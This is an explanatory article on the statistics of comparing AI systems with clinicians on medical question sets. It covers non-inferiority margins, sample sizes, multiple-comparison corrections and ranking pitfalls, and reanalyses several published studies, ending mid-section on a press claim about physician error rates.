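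A confidence interval gives the same answers without a separate calculation. Under the European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), a trial shows non-inferiority if the whole two-sided 95% interval lies above minus the margin, and equivalence if the whole interval lies between minus the margin and plus the margin. Each of the two one-sided tests then has a threshold of 2.5%. Some researchers use 5% for each, which corresponds to a 90% interval and makes a match easier to show.

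The table applies the EMA's rule to four results, with a 10-point margin and separate questions for each side.

| AI system | Clinicians | 95% interval for the AI system's lead | Significant difference? | Non-inferior? | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 of 60 | 45 of 60 | −4 to 24 | No | Yes | No |
| 48 of 60 | 48 of 60 | −14 to 14 | No | No | No |
| 480 of 600 | 480 of 600 | −5 to 5 | No | Yes | Yes |
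| 760 of 1,000 | 800 of 1,000 | −7.6 to −0.4 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In the second row the scores are identical, but 60 questions are too few to rule out a 10-point deficit. In the last row the AI system is significantly less accurate than the clinicians but still equivalent to them at the 10-point margin. Both can be true because the study shows a deficit that is greater than zero but smaller than 10 points. Whether "equivalent" is a fair description depends on whether 10 points was a sensible margin.

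Some papers define a match without any margin. Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula call two model set-ups equivalent if the smaller model's accuracy falls within the larger model's 95% confidence interval. The lack of a margin mattered little on their set of 7,663 questions, where the interval around a score of 80% extends only about 1 point either side, before they widened it to allow for grading errors. On 25 questions, however, the interval around 80% runs from 61% to 91%, so a smaller model that scored 64% would count as equivalent. The rule is easier to meet with fewer questions, so, as with a non-significant difference, a study can report a match because it has too little data to show otherwise.

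### What counts as an acceptable difference?

Drug trials have two kinds of margin. The larger one, which the FDA calls M1, is the entire benefit of the established drug over a placebo. Ruling out a loss of that size shows only that the new drug has some effect. The smaller one, M2, is the largest loss of benefit that would be clinically acceptable.

The FDA gives the example of reteplase, a clot-dissolving drug for heart attacks. Pooled trials of the established drug streptokinase showed that it lowered the death rate by 2.6 percentage points compared with a placebo, and the lower end of the confidence interval was 2.1 points. The FDA decided that a new drug should keep at least half of that 2.1-point benefit. The reteplase trial therefore had to rule out a death rate more than about 1 percentage point higher than with streptokinase. It did, and the FDA approved the drug.

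In a multiple-choice examination with four options, guessing is equivalent to a placebo. If clinicians score 80% and guessing would score 25%, staying within a margin of 55 points would show only that the AI system is better than guessing. A claim to match clinicians therefore needs a smaller margin, based on a judgement about how extra errors would affect patients. If one wrong answer in five delayed a patient's treatment, a 10-point margin would allow up to two extra delays per 100 patients, which might be tolerable for minor skin complaints but not for chest pain.

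The EMA recommends asking clinical experts or patient representatives when there is little evidence about which differences matter. It also expects the margin to be smaller than the difference an ordinary trial would aim to detect. Researchers who consider a 10-point lead important can hardly dismiss a deficit of the same size. The 10-point margin in the running example is only an illustration and would be too generous for many clinical tasks.

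A defensible margin may need more questions than researchers can get. The EMA says they should then acknowledge that they cannot show what they hoped to, and that defining "an arbitrary achievable margin" instead is not good practice.

The two agencies differ on whether other advantages can justify a wider margin. This matters for AI, which may be cheaper or faster than a clinician. The FDA allows a larger M2 if the new drug has been shown to have an important advantage, such as better safety. The EMA does not accept an assumed advantage as a reason for a wider margin at the planning stage. It prefers researchers to demonstrate the advantage separately, then weigh it against any loss of effectiveness. The EMA's approach seems better for question sets, because written questions give no evidence about cost or waiting times in a clinic.

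### Why the margin should be in points

Calling two accuracies equivalent whenever Cohen's h is below 0.2, the conventional threshold for a "small" effect, would still allow the AI system to be less accurate than clinicians. The table shows how far its accuracy could fall under that rule, and how much its errors could increase under either that rule or a 10-point margin.

| Clinicians' accuracy | Lowest AI accuracy with h = 0.2 | Increase in errors with h = 0.2 | Increase in errors with a 10-point margin |
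|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 1.2 times | 1.2 times |
| 80% | 71% | 1.4 times | 1.5 times |
| 95% | 90% | 2 times | 3 times |
| 99% | 96% | 4 times | 11 times |

With clinicians at 99%, a "small" h would let the AI system make four times as many errors as they do. The 10-point margin is even worse because it would allow ten extra errors per 100 questions, but clinicians who make only one can see this and object. When accuracy is high, it helps to set the margin by counting errors. For example, allowing at most one extra error per 100 questions gives a 1-point margin.

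Antibiotic researchers faced the same problem. In the 1990s, American trials commonly used a 20-point margin when the better drug cured 70% to 79% of patients, and narrower margins when cure rates were higher. A 1997 European guideline proposed a 10-point margin for all cure rates, but warned that a smaller one might be necessary when cure rates were above 90%.

Margins set in standard deviations have the same weakness as h. *"Digital Clinicians" Performing Obesity Medication Self-Injection Education*, a 2025 trial, compared patient education by a digital clinician with education by a nurse. Its margin was two-thirds of a standard deviation on a questionnaire about patients' confidence in injecting themselves, or about 1 point on a 10-point scale. The researchers calculated that they needed only 28 people per group. At 80% accuracy, the standard deviation of a single right-or-wrong answer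 is 40 percentage points, so the same rule would give a margin of 27 percentage points. A system that scored 54% could then count as matching clinicians who scored 80%.

### Fixing the margin before the data

If researchers choose the margin after seeing the results, they can nearly always find one that the interval satisfies. In the second row of the earlier table, where both sides scored 48 out of 60, a 15-point margin would turn a failure into a finding of equivalence. The EMA strongly discourages setting or changing a margin afterwards, because it is hard to convince anyone that the data did not influence the choice. The same objection applies when researchers try to show that AI is better, fail, and then report non-inferiority instead.

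The EMA and the FDA wrote their guidance for drug trials, so it does not bind researchers who give an examination to a chatbot, but the reasoning still applies. Reporting standards call for the same information. The EQUATOR Network's *Update to CONSORT checklist for reporting noninferiority and equivalence trials* (2013) announced a revised version of CONSORT, a widely used checklist of what a trial report should contain. Under the revised version, researchers should state the margin and why they chose it, base the sample size on it, and interpret the interval in relation to it.

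Drug researchers often leave readers unable to check that they set the margin in time. Reinaud, Mavoungou and colleagues (2025), in *Reporting of Noninferiority Margins on ClinicalTrials.gov*, examined 327 non-inferiority trials added to the main American trial registry in 2022 and 2023. Only 30 of them (9.2%) gave the margin at registration, and only six of those gave a reason for it. In an older group of trials, 94% of the published reports gave the margin but only 41% gave a reason for it. Among the reports that stated an error rate, 35% used the 2.5% one-sided threshold and 22% used the more lenient 5%. Researchers comparing AI with clinicians can avoid these doubts by publishing a dated protocol that gives the margin, the reason for it, the threshold and the method for calculating the interval.

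### How many questions does a margin require?

The sample-size formula resembles the one for detecting a difference, with the margin in place of the difference. *Home-Based Digital Exercise Versus Hospital Physiotherapy for Plantar Fasciitis*, a comparison of treatments for heel pain, gives the general version. With equal numbers on each side and no true difference, it becomes

n per side = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p) / margin²,

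where p is the accuracy of both sides and 0.84 gives 80% power. At 80% accuracy, p(1 − p) is 0.16, so a 10-point margin takes about 250 questions per side. Ruling out a 10-point deficit therefore takes about as many questions as detecting one. A 5-point margin takes about 1,000.

If both sides answer the same questions, the formula becomes

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × D / margin²,

where D is the share of discordant items.

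| Margin | Separate questions, per side | Same questions, 10% discordant | Same questions, 20% discordant | Same questions, 30% discordant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 250 | 80 | 160 | 235 |
| 5 points | 1,000 | 315 | 630 | 940 |

Pairing does not reduce the number of questions needed if the discordant share reaches 32%, as it would if the AI's errors were unrelated to the clinicians'. The figure of 80 questions is rough because only about eight of them would be discordant.

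These numbers are for non-inferiority. Equivalence requires the whole interval to stay within the margin in both directions, which takes about 336 questions per side for a 10-point margin and 1,350 for a 5-point one. With 60 questions per side and scores near 80%, the interval is about 28 points wide, so it cannot fit within the 20-point range that a 10-point margin allows, however close the scores are.

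These figures assume that the AI system and the clinicians have the same true accuracy. If clinicians have 80% accuracy and the AI system is really 3 points worse, a study needs about 540 questions per side, instead of 250, to show non-inferiority at a 10-point margin. If the AI system is 5 points better, about 100 are enough. An AI system that is more accurate than clinicians can therefore pass a non-inferiority test with a fairly small question set, as in the running example. Planning a study around such a lead is risky, because the study will probably be too small if the lead does not exist.

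When the clinicians and the AI system answer separate sets of questions, researchers can also save clinicians' time by giving the AI system more questions. If the AI system answers four times as many, a study with a 10-point margin needs about 157 questions for the clinicians and 628 for the AI system. The clinicians would still need to answer at least about 125, however many the AI system answered.

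### A non-inferiority claim from 25 questions

In *Performance of Physicians and AI Systems on Pulmonary Thromboembolism Questions*, Ekingen and Ucdal (2025) set a margin in advance but had far too few questions to use it. They took 25 multiple-choice questions on blood clots in the lungs from open-access examination materials. Seventeen physicians (seven specialists in emergency medicine, five in internal medicine and five in lung medicine) answered them, as did three models that are now long out of date, ChatGPT-4, Claude 2 and Google's Med-PaLM 2.

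| Group | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency medicine | 113 of 175 | 64.6% |
| Internal medicine | 100 of 125 | 80% |
| Lung medicine | 100 of 125 | 80% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 18 of 25 | 72% |
| Claude 2 | 20 of 25 | 80% |
| Med-PaLM 2 | 18 of 25 | 72% |

Ekingen and Ucdal used a non-inferiority margin of 10 percentage points. They describe this as consistent with FDA guidance on comparing medical devices, but cite no such document. They conclude that ChatGPT-4 and Med-PaLM 2 were non-inferior to the internal medicine and lung specialists because the models scored only 8 points lower, which is within the margin.

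This compares the margin with the observed gap and ignores the uncertainty. The paper's methods section gives the correct rule, to compare the margin with the lower end of a 95% confidence interval, but the results include no such interval. Applying Newcombe's method to the published totals gives an interval of −28 to +8 points. The models could have been as much as 28 points worse than the specialists, so the study did not show non-inferiority at a 10-point margin. Claude 2's score was identical to the specialists', but its interval runs from −20 to +14 points, so the study did not show non-inferiority for Claude 2 either.

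By the same calculation, a model would have needed at least 23 correct answers out of 25 (92%) to pass, 12 percentage points more than the specialists scored. A model with an underlying accuracy of 80% would score that high only about 10% of the time.

The paper also reports that the same 8-point gap was statistically significant (z = 2.05, p = 0.04), and concludes from this that the two models performed below the specialist level. A gap can be both significant and within the margin, as in the study with 1,000 questions per side. But for an 8-point gap and a 10-point margin, the interval would have to extend less than 2 points either side of the estimate, which would take about 3,500 questions per side and is impossible with 25. The published p-value is also wrong. A two-proportion z-test on 18 out of 25 and 100 out of 125 gives a z of 0.89 and a p-value of 0.37. Even combining the two models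 and both specialist groups lowers the p-value only to 0.21.

The paper's other significant z-test has the same problem. Claude 2 scored 15.4 points higher than the emergency physicians. Ekingen and Ucdal report a z of 2.18 and a p-value of 0.03 for this difference, but the totals give 1.53 and 0.13.

The paper states that 25 questions gave 80% power to detect a 15-point difference from a starting accuracy of 70%. Detecting a difference between 70% and 85% with that power takes about 120 questions per group. With 25 per group, power is about 25%, or about 38% if five physicians' 125 answers count as independent. The paper also reports 81% power, calculated after the study from the observed 15.4-point lead. That cannot be right, because the paper's own p-value of 0.03 corresponds to an observed power of about 59%.

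The paper's data are also inconsistent. The number of physicians listed as answering each question correctly adds up to 118 for emergency medicine, not the reported 113, and to 104 for each of the other two groups, not the reported 100. All three models are described in the text as answering the second question correctly but are marked wrong in the table.

These discrepancies affect the main conclusion. If the question-by-question counts are right, the internal medicine and lung specialists each scored 83.2%, and ChatGPT-4 and Med-PaLM 2 were 11.2 points behind. Both models would then fall outside the margin even before allowing for uncertainty.

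The intervals from the totals also treat each group's 125 answers as independent, although they came from five people answering the same 25 questions. Comparing the printed counts question by question avoids this. Each model then scores 11 points below the ten internal medicine and lung specialists, with a 95% interval from 27 points behind to 5 points ahead. This interval allows for the choice of questions but not the choice of specialists. It is only as reliable as the printed counts, but it leads to the same conclusion as the interval from the totals.

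### Easy questions make a match easier to show

A badly designed study tends to miss differences. This makes superiority harder to show in an ordinary test, but it helps researchers reach the conclusion they want in a non-inferiority or equivalence test. The FDA warns that sloppiness is particularly harmful in non-inferiority trials for this reason. Both agencies ask whether a trial had *assay sensitivity*, the ability to detect a difference if there was one.

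A question set can be too easy to reveal a difference in accuracy. If the AI system and the clinician both answer 60 out of 60 questions correctly, Newcombe's interval for the difference runs from −6 to +6 points, which shows equivalence at a 10-point margin. Any two competent respondents would probably get the same result. Easy questions can also make a real gap look smaller. If the AI system is 16 points worse on difficult cases, but half of the questions are so easy that everyone gets them right, the gap over the whole set is 8 points, which is inside the margin.

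Drug researchers can check for assay sensitivity by including a placebo group and confirming that the established drug beats the placebo. Researchers using clinical questions could include a group expected to do worse, such as students or junior trainees. If experienced clinicians don't clearly outscore that group, similar scores for the clinicians and the AI system are little evidence that the two are equally accurate. The radiology examination discussed earlier included this kind of check, because it tested residents in three different years of training and their accuracy differed.

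### A planned comparison with intensive care specialists

*Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage*, a 2026 study, specified non-inferiority in advance as its primary analysis. Its patients had bleeding around the brain from a burst aneurysm, which can later lead to a dangerous shortage of blood to part of the brain. A version of ChatGPT and two experienced intensive care specialists estimated each patient's risk of this complication in three phases, as more clinical information became available.

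The study compared discrimination, which is how well the estimates separate patients who develop the complication from those who do not. A common measure is the proportion of all pairs, with one patient from each group, in which the patient with the complication received the higher risk estimate. A tie counts as half.

ChatGPT was non-inferior to the specialists in all three phases. But it gave its estimates as probabilities, while the specialists chose from four risk categories. Four categories produce many ties, so a respondent using a finer scale may appear to discriminate better without knowing any more. When the researchers sorted ChatGPT's probabilities into the same four categories, they could no longer show non-inferiority in the first phase.

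This result means that part of the original finding may have come from the format of the answers, which the researchers report openly. It does not show that ChatGPT was worse in the first phase, because failing to show non-inferiority is not evidence of inferiority. The researchers also note that ChatGPT falsely reassured fewer patients because it rated risks more cautiously, but they do not count this as a demonstrated safety benefit. They limit their conclusions to the model they tested and recommend that clinicians verify its output.

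A claim that an AI system matches clinicians has a better basis when the non-inferiority test was planned in advance than when an interval happens to satisfy a margin. In the comparison by Prem and colleagues, the lower end of the interval for the LLMs' lead was −0.2 points, which would satisfy even a 1-point margin, but they had not planned a non-inferiority test. Readers can still reasonably compare that interval with a margin based on what their hospital could tolerate, provided that they do not choose the margin to fit the result.

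### The probability of a match

A Bayesian analysis can directly give the probability that the true difference lies within the margin. Mwaniki and colleagues used a Bayesian model to compare ratings of LLMs and clinicians. For right-or-wrong answers, the simple method with uniform priors is enough. In the running example with separate questions, it gives a 99.7% probability that the AI system is no more than 10 points worse than the clinician, but only about a 51% probability that the two are within 10 points of each other.

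These figures are consistent with the tests, which showed non-inferiority but not equivalence. For Ekingen and Ucdal's study, the same method gives a probability of about 55% that ChatGPT-4 was no more than 10 points worse than the internal medicine specialists. Few people would call a model non-inferior when that probability is so close to 50%.

The researchers still have to set the margin and the required probability, such as 95%, in advance. They also have to justify the prior, which matters more here than in a test for a difference. Before any data, uniform priors give only a 19% probability that the two accuracies are within 10 points of each other, while the narrower prior described earlier, a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points, gives 95%. With the narrower prior, the probability is still about 95% after the 60 questions in the running example, so nearly all of the support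 for equivalence comes from the prior. Researchers who report such a probability should therefore give its value before the data as well as after.

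## When does a significant result mislead?

A significant result from a small study usually exaggerates the difference. Suppose the AI system's true accuracy is 10 points higher than the clinician's, and each answers a separate set of 60 questions. If scores average about 80%, the standard error of the difference is 7.3 points, so the observed lead must be about 14 points to be significant. Because scores change in whole questions, the AI system has to be nine questions ahead, or 15 points. Only about 28% of such studies would find a significant lead, and nearly all of those would overstate the true lead by at least half.

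Significant results also become less trustworthy when researchers make many comparisons, because some will look impressive by luck alone.

### Errors of size and sign

Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, describe two errors that a significant result can contain. In a Type S error the sign is wrong, so the side that appears to be ahead is really behind. In a Type M error the magnitude is wrong. They measure Type M error with an exaggeration ratio, which is the average size of the significant differences divided by the true difference. The table applies their method to studies with 60 separate questions per side and scores near 80%.

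| True lead | Chance of a significant result | Average significant gap | Exaggeration ratio | Significant results with the wrong side ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 6% | 17 points | 8.6 | 22% |
| 5 points | 11% | 18 points | 3.5 | 4% |
| 10 points | 28% | 19 points | 1.9 | 0.2% |
| 20 points | 78% | 23 points | 1.1 | Almost none |

Among significant results, the average observed gap barely changes as the true lead grows from 2 points to 10. A significant 18-point lead on 60 questions therefore reflects the number of questions more than the size of the AI system's advantage.

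The exaggeration comes from looking only at significant results. If 100 teams ran the study with a true lead of 10 points, about 28 would get a significant result, with an average gap of 19 points. The other 72 would find an average lead of about 7 points, and the average across all 100 would be 10. If a journal published only the significant studies, the published lead would be nearly double the true one, even if no team had made a mistake.

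Giving the AI and the clinicians the same questions only slightly reduces the lead needed for significance. With 12 discordant items among 60 questions, the exact McNemar test gives a significant result only if the split is at least 10 to 2, a lead of 13 percentage points.

According to Gelman and Carlin, exaggerated effect sizes become a problem when power is below 50%, and errors of sign when it is below 10%. One of their examples is a survey that found a 17-point difference in voting preferences between women at different stages of the menstrual cycle, with a p-value of 0.035. Voters rarely change sides during a campaign, so Gelman and Carlin considered 2 points to be at the upper end of the plausible range. The standard error was 8.1 points. If the true difference was 2 points, a significant result from such a survey would have the wrong sign 24% of the time and would be almost ten times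 too large on average.

The assumed true difference has to come from outside the study, such as larger studies of similar systems. Using the observed difference would make almost any significant study look adequate. For example, in the comparison by Kilci and colleagues, each of the two best models led the emergency physician by 7 points, with a standard error of about 3. If earlier work suggested a true lead of 3 points, a study of that size would reach significance only about 17% of the time before any correction, and those significant results would overstate the lead by a factor of about 2.5 on average.

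*Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* objects to this use of outside guesses. Someone who doubts a result can always assume a smaller true effect, and the calculation will then nearly always support the doubt. The paper recommends testing against the smallest effect that would matter and reporting the critical effect size, which *The Benefits of Reporting Critical-Effect-Size Values* defines as the smallest effect that can reach significance in a given study. In the running example it is the 14 points, and calculating it requires no guess about the true lead. Gelman (2016) writes in *More on my paper with John Carlin on Type M and Type S errors* that he would not typically use the tools, because he doesn't want to summarise data by significance at all.

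The selection effect occurs whichever side of this dispute is right. For a question set of ordinary size, the critical effect size is probably the more useful number to publish, because any reader can understand a warning such as "In this study, only a difference of 14 points or more could have been significant."

### How quickly comparisons multiply

For ten independent tests at the 5% level with no true differences, the chance of at least one false positive is

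1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40.

*Controlling false positive rates in research and its clinical implications* gives the same figure, along with 14% for three tests and 54% for 15.

Studies of AI and clinicians can easily make more than ten comparisons. Comparing four models with three grades of clinician takes 12 comparisons, and repeating them in six specialties takes 72. Also comparing the models with each other and the grades with each other increases the number, because k respondents form k(k − 1)/2 pairs. Nine models and three grades, for example, form 66 pairs.

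Tests within one study are rarely independent, since all the models answer the same questions and are compared with the same clinicians. If those clinicians happen to score unusually low, every model looks better by comparison. The chance of at least one false positive is therefore usually lower than the formula for independent tests gives, but the average number of false positives doesn't depend on independence. With 72 comparisons and no true differences, that average is 72 × 0.05 = 3.6.

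### Three corrections applied to the same p-values

Suppose researchers compare five AI systems with the same clinicians and get p-values of 0.004, 0.011, 0.020, 0.045 and 0.30. Without correction, four of the five differences are significant. The table shows the threshold for each p-value under three common corrections, and whether the p-value meets it.

| System | P-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg |
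|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.004 | 0.010, yes | 0.010, yes | 0.010, yes |
| B | 0.011 | 0.010, no | 0.0125, yes | 0.020, yes |
| C | 0.020 | 0.010, no | 0.0167, no | 0.030, yes |
| D | 0.045 | 0.010, no | Stopped | 0.040, no |
| E | 0.30 | 0.010, no | Stopped | 0.050, no |

The Bonferroni threshold is 0.05/5 = 0.010 for every test, and only system A passes.

Holm's method, from *A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure* (1979), first compares the smallest p-value with the Bonferroni threshold. If it passes, the method compares the next p-value with 0.05 divided by 4, the next with 0.05 divided by 3, and so on until one fails. That p-value and all later ones count as non-significant. Systems A and B pass. Both methods keep the chance of any false positive at or below 5%, whether or not the tests are independent, and Holm's never finds fewer differences than Bonferroni's. Holm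 concluded that researchers should use his method wherever they use Bonferroni's, which seems right when the aim is only to test.

*Controlling the False Discovery Rate* (Benjamini and Hochberg, 1995) describes a method that allows more false positives in return for more power, while limiting their expected share among the significant results. The m p-values are ranked from smallest to largest, and each is compared with 0.05 × i/m, where i is its rank, starting with the largest. The first p-value at or below its threshold is significant, and so is every smaller one. Here 0.30 is above 0.05 and 0.045 is above 0.04, but 0.020 is below 0.03, so the results for systems A, B and C are significant. The paper's proof assumes that the tests are independent.

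Benjamini and Hochberg applied their false discovery rate method to a trial of two clot-dissolving treatments in 421 heart attack patients. Of 15 comparisons of cardiac and other events, nine had p-values below 0.05. The Bonferroni correction left three significant, and their method left four. The fourth was the reduction in deaths, with a p-value of 0.0095.

A hospital choosing one AI system from several should prefer Holm's method, because a single false positive could lead it to buy the wrong system. Benjamini and Hochberg recommend their own method for problems such as separate decisions about many subgroups, where a small share of errors is tolerable.

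Some researchers reject routine correction for multiple comparisons. *Six Persistent Research Misconceptions* calls it absurd to reduce false positives by missing more real differences without weighing how serious and how frequent each error is. It is also odd for the evidence on one AI system to become weaker because the researchers tested four others. But that argument is less convincing when a paper's headline result is the best of 27 comparisons. Naming one main comparison in advance avoids much of the difficulty, and the paper can then report the rest with confidence intervals and uncorrected p-values.

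### Correction makes "no significant difference" easier to find

Correcting for multiple comparisons, like using a conservative test, makes a non-significant result more likely, which helps anyone hoping to report parity. With 60 questions per side and a Bonferroni correction for 27 comparisons, the observed gap has to reach about 23 percentage points to be significant, and the power to detect a true gap of 10 points falls from about 28% to about 4%. A researcher who wanted to report "no significant difference" could make that result almost certain by adding models to the study, because each model adds comparisons to correct for.

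Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) made this many comparisons in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Radiologists’ Support in Multidisciplinary Breast Cancer*. They wrote 50 yes-or-no questions based on clinical guidelines, 24 about imaging and 26 about diagnosis and treatment. Nine LLMs, all now out of date, answered each question three times. Nine radiologists (three residents, three fellows and three attending physicians, the most senior grade) answered each question once. Each model and each grade of radiologist therefore scored between 0 and 3 on every question. The p-values below include the Benjamini–Hochberg correction.

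None of the 27 comparisons between a model and a clinician grade on the 26 clinical questions was significant. Yet the models' average scores ranged from 2.35 to 3.00 (78% to 100% correct), while the three clinician grades scored 92% to 94%. ChatGLM scored 15 percentage points below the attending physicians, with a p-value of 0.44. A rough 95% interval for that gap, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations, is about zero to 31 points.

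Across all 50 questions, the models scored between 2.00 and 2.92 (67% to 97%) and the physicians between 2.44 and 2.64 (81% to 88%). ChatGPT-4o scored significantly higher than all three grades of physician, and four other models scored significantly higher than the fellows. The other 20 comparisons were not significant.

One of those 20 was between Ernie Bot 3.5, which scored 2.00, and the attending physicians, who scored 2.64. The gap of 21 points had a p-value of 0.08. Reconstructing the scores from the published summary gives an uncorrected p-value of about 0.02, so the correction probably turned a significant deficit into a non-significant one. The rough interval puts the attending physicians 8 to 35 points ahead. Jiang and colleagues describe Ernie Bot's performance as weak, but a reader who took "not significant" to mean "equal" would count it among the models that matched senior radiologists.

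Claude 3 Opus had the same corrected p-value of 0.08 against the attending physicians, but it was 4 points ahead of them. This is partly because the Benjamini–Hochberg method can give several comparisons the same corrected value. Another reason is that the study's Wilcoxon rank-sum test uses only the order of the scores, not the size of the differences between them. Claude gave the same answer all three times to every question, so it scored 3 on 46 questions and 0 on four. Three physicians who sometimes disagree get fewer perfect scores, even if their average is nearly as high.

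Equivalence and non-inferiority tests need their own correction when researchers run several. *Familywise Error Control for Mean Equivalence Tests* (2020) develops corrections for comparing every pair of groups. A simpler case is testing nine models for non-inferiority to clinicians. With a 10-point margin and 80% accuracy, the Bonferroni correction raises the number of questions needed per side from about 250 to about 420, which rightly makes parity harder to claim.

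### Subgroups of two to ten questions

Many papers divide a question set by specialty and compare the scores within each. If 60 questions cover 12 specialties equally, each has five. Suppose an AI system and a clinician both have an underlying accuracy of 80% in every specialty, and their errors are unrelated. In any one specialty, their scores have a 22% chance of differing by 40 percentage points or more. The chance of such a difference in at least one of the 12 is 95%. A paper could then report that the AI system "excels in nephrology but struggles in cardiology" even though its underlying accuracy is the same in both.

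Significance tests offer little help with so few questions. The exact McNemar test needs at least six discordant items to reach significance, so it cannot show a significant difference on five or fewer shared questions. With ten, accuracy must differ by at least 60 percentage points. The small number of questions may therefore have guaranteed a finding of "no significant difference in any specialty".

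A significant difference in one subgroup and a non-significant one in another also don't show that the AI system's advantage varies. In the breast cancer study, ChatGPT-4o outscored the residents by a significant 14 points on imaging questions (p = 0.04) and a non-significant 5 points on clinical ones (p = 0.49). Testing whether the lead depends on the topic requires comparing the two leads. They differ by 9 points, with a rough 95% interval of −4 to 22, so the lead could be the same for both topics.

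### What a league table leaves out

A ranking can place one model above another even when their scores barely differ. On the full breast cancer set, ChatGPT-4 and ChatGPT-4o mini tied for second place among the models with 2.78. Two Claude models ranked below them with 2.76, a difference of one correct answer out of 150.

The top score in a ranking also tends to be too high. Suppose nine models all have a true accuracy of 80% and each answers its own 60 questions. On average, the best will score about 88% and the worst about 72%. If a paper then compares only the winner with clinicians whose true accuracy is also 80%, it will show a false lead of about 8 points on average. The spread in scores is smaller if the models answer the same questions and tend to miss the same ones.

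Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy of Large Language Models When Answering Clinical Research Questions*, ranked LLMs and people in a network meta-analysis of 168 studies published up to October 2024. This method combines direct and indirect comparisons. If one study compares ChatGPT-4 with physicians and another compares ChatGPT-4 with Claude, the two together give an estimate of how Claude compares with physicians.

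The ranking score is SUCRA, short for "surface under the cumulative ranking curve". The analysis estimates how probable each rank is for each entrant, and SUCRA converts the average rank to a scale from 0 to 1:

SUCRA = (k − average rank) / (k − 1),

where k is the number of entrants. An entrant that is certain to be best scores 1, and one that is certain to be worst scores 0.

On multiple-choice questions, ChatGPT-4o came first with a score of 0.9207 and Aeyeconsult, an eye-care chatbot, came second with 0.9187. With 30 entrants, counting people as one, these scores correspond to average ranks of 3.30 and 3.36, a difference that gives little reason to prefer one chatbot to the other.

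With only two entrants, an entrant's SUCRA is the probability that it is better than the other. In the running example with separate questions, that probability was about 91% for the AI system, so its SUCRA would be 0.91. SUCRA doesn't measure accuracy or the size of any difference. Scores of 81% and 79% on 1,500 questions per side would give the same value, although the lead is 2 points instead of 10.

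First place can also be very uncertain. Wang and colleagues ranked humans first at including the correct diagnosis among their top three suggestions, with a SUCRA of 0.7126. With eight entrants, this corresponds to an average rank of 3.0, and none of the differences between entrants was statistically significant. Wang and colleagues advise caution because the result rests on few studies, but they still conclude that humans are more accurate on this task.

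Its rankings by specialty need at least as much care. Google's Bard came first in orthopaedics with 0.7219, although it scored only 0.4443 across all multiple-choice questions. Bard scored 100% on 120 orthopaedic questions in one study in the analysis, and a single result like that can strongly affect the ranking in a specialty with few studies.

Efthimiou and White (2019), in *The dark side of the force*, explain that picking the best performer in a network meta-analysis, by SUCRA or any other measure, exaggerates its advantage. They recommend shrinkage, which pulls every estimate towards the group average, with imprecise estimates pulled furthest. For example, if true accuracies typically varied by 5 points around an average of 80%, shrinkage would lower the estimate for a model that scored 88% on 60 questions to about 84%.

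For a single question set, researchers can also resample the questions thousands of times and count how often each system ranks first. A system that ranks first in 40% of the resamples may still be listed first in the table, but the table should show that percentage beside its name.

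## What can no test or interval correct?

No test or interval can correct a flaw that would recur in every repeat of the study. The methods described so far allow for chance, mainly in which questions the researchers drew. They assume that the questions are relevant, the marking is right, and the AI system and the clinicians worked under fair conditions.

If the marking favours one side, adding questions only narrows the interval around the wrong value. Suppose an AI system and a clinician are equally accurate, at about 80%, but a flaw in the marking gives the AI system a false lead of 5 percentage points. With 60 separate questions per side, the 95% interval would be wide enough to contain the true difference of zero in about 89% of studies. With 600 per side, it would contain zero in about 42% of studies, and with 6,000, almost never.

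### Choosing the questions

In *Evaluation of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbots for providing sexual health information*, Latt, Aung and colleagues (2025) tested three chatbots on 195 real questions from callers to a Melbourne clinic. The chatbots were based on GPT-3.5, a model that is long out of date. The clinic's nurses had answered 192 of the questions correctly (98.5%), and the researchers scored the chatbots only on those 192. The best chatbot, Alice, which had information from the clinic's website and national guidelines, scored 85.2%.

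Scoring the chatbots only on questions the nurses answered correctly fixes the nurses' accuracy at 100% and removes every question that a chatbot could have beaten them on. This made little difference here because only three questions were removed. Restoring them would reduce the nurses' lead over Alice from 14.8 percentage points to between 13.0 and 14.5, depending on how Alice answered them. Latt and colleagues state the restriction in the abstract and say they meant the nurses' answers as a benchmark, not a direct comparison.

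On harder questions, the same rule could reverse a result. In the running example, the clinician answered 45 of 60 questions correctly. Suppose the AI system answered 44 of those 45 correctly, plus 7 that the clinician missed. Scoring only the 45 would turn the AI system's 10-point lead (85% to 75%) into a 2-point deficit (98% to 100%).

The mix of questions also affects which chatbot scores higher. Of the 192 questions in the Melbourne study, 78 were about the clinic itself, such as its opening hours, and 114 were about sexual health in general. Standard ChatGPT, which had not been given information about the clinic, scored 39.3% on the first type and 82.2% on the second. Azure, a chatbot restricted to information the researchers supplied, scored about 69% on both. Azure scored higher overall, 69.3% to 64.8%, although ChatGPT was 13 points ahead on general questions. If fewer than about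 30% of the questions had been about the clinic, ChatGPT would have scored higher overall.

Azure's score also depended on how the researchers treated questions it could not answer. Leaving out 24 such questions raised its score to 79.2%, and the published percentages imply that all 24 had been counted as wrong. If the caller then phones a nurse, "I can't answer that" may be much better than a wrong answer.

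*Large Language Models in Infectious Diseases*, the 2026 review of 31 studies, reports 92% accuracy on informal questions like those on social media and 69% on formal questions about guidelines. It also found that 68% of the studies used invented or curated cases, which lack much of the ambiguity and incompleteness of real medical records. Readers often can't tell what kind of questions a score covers. In *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation*, Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues (2026) examined 18,707 consumer health queries from six public test sets. They write that such tests rarely describe their queries, and compare this to publishing a clinical trial without saying which patients were eligible.

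### A human error rate from somewhere else

For *Dr. GPT Will See You Now, but Should It?* (2025), Mingole, Majumdar and colleagues ran a competition at Penn State in which 34 people asked 212 real or imagined health questions, choosing among four LLMs. Physicians judged 76.2% of the responses to be accurate. Penn State's press release, *Calling Doctor GPT*, says that the AI error rate exceeded 20%, "roughly double the error rate of human physicians". The Spanish health news site Infosalus repeated the comparison in a subheading of *¿Preguntas a la IA cuestiones médicas?* (2026).

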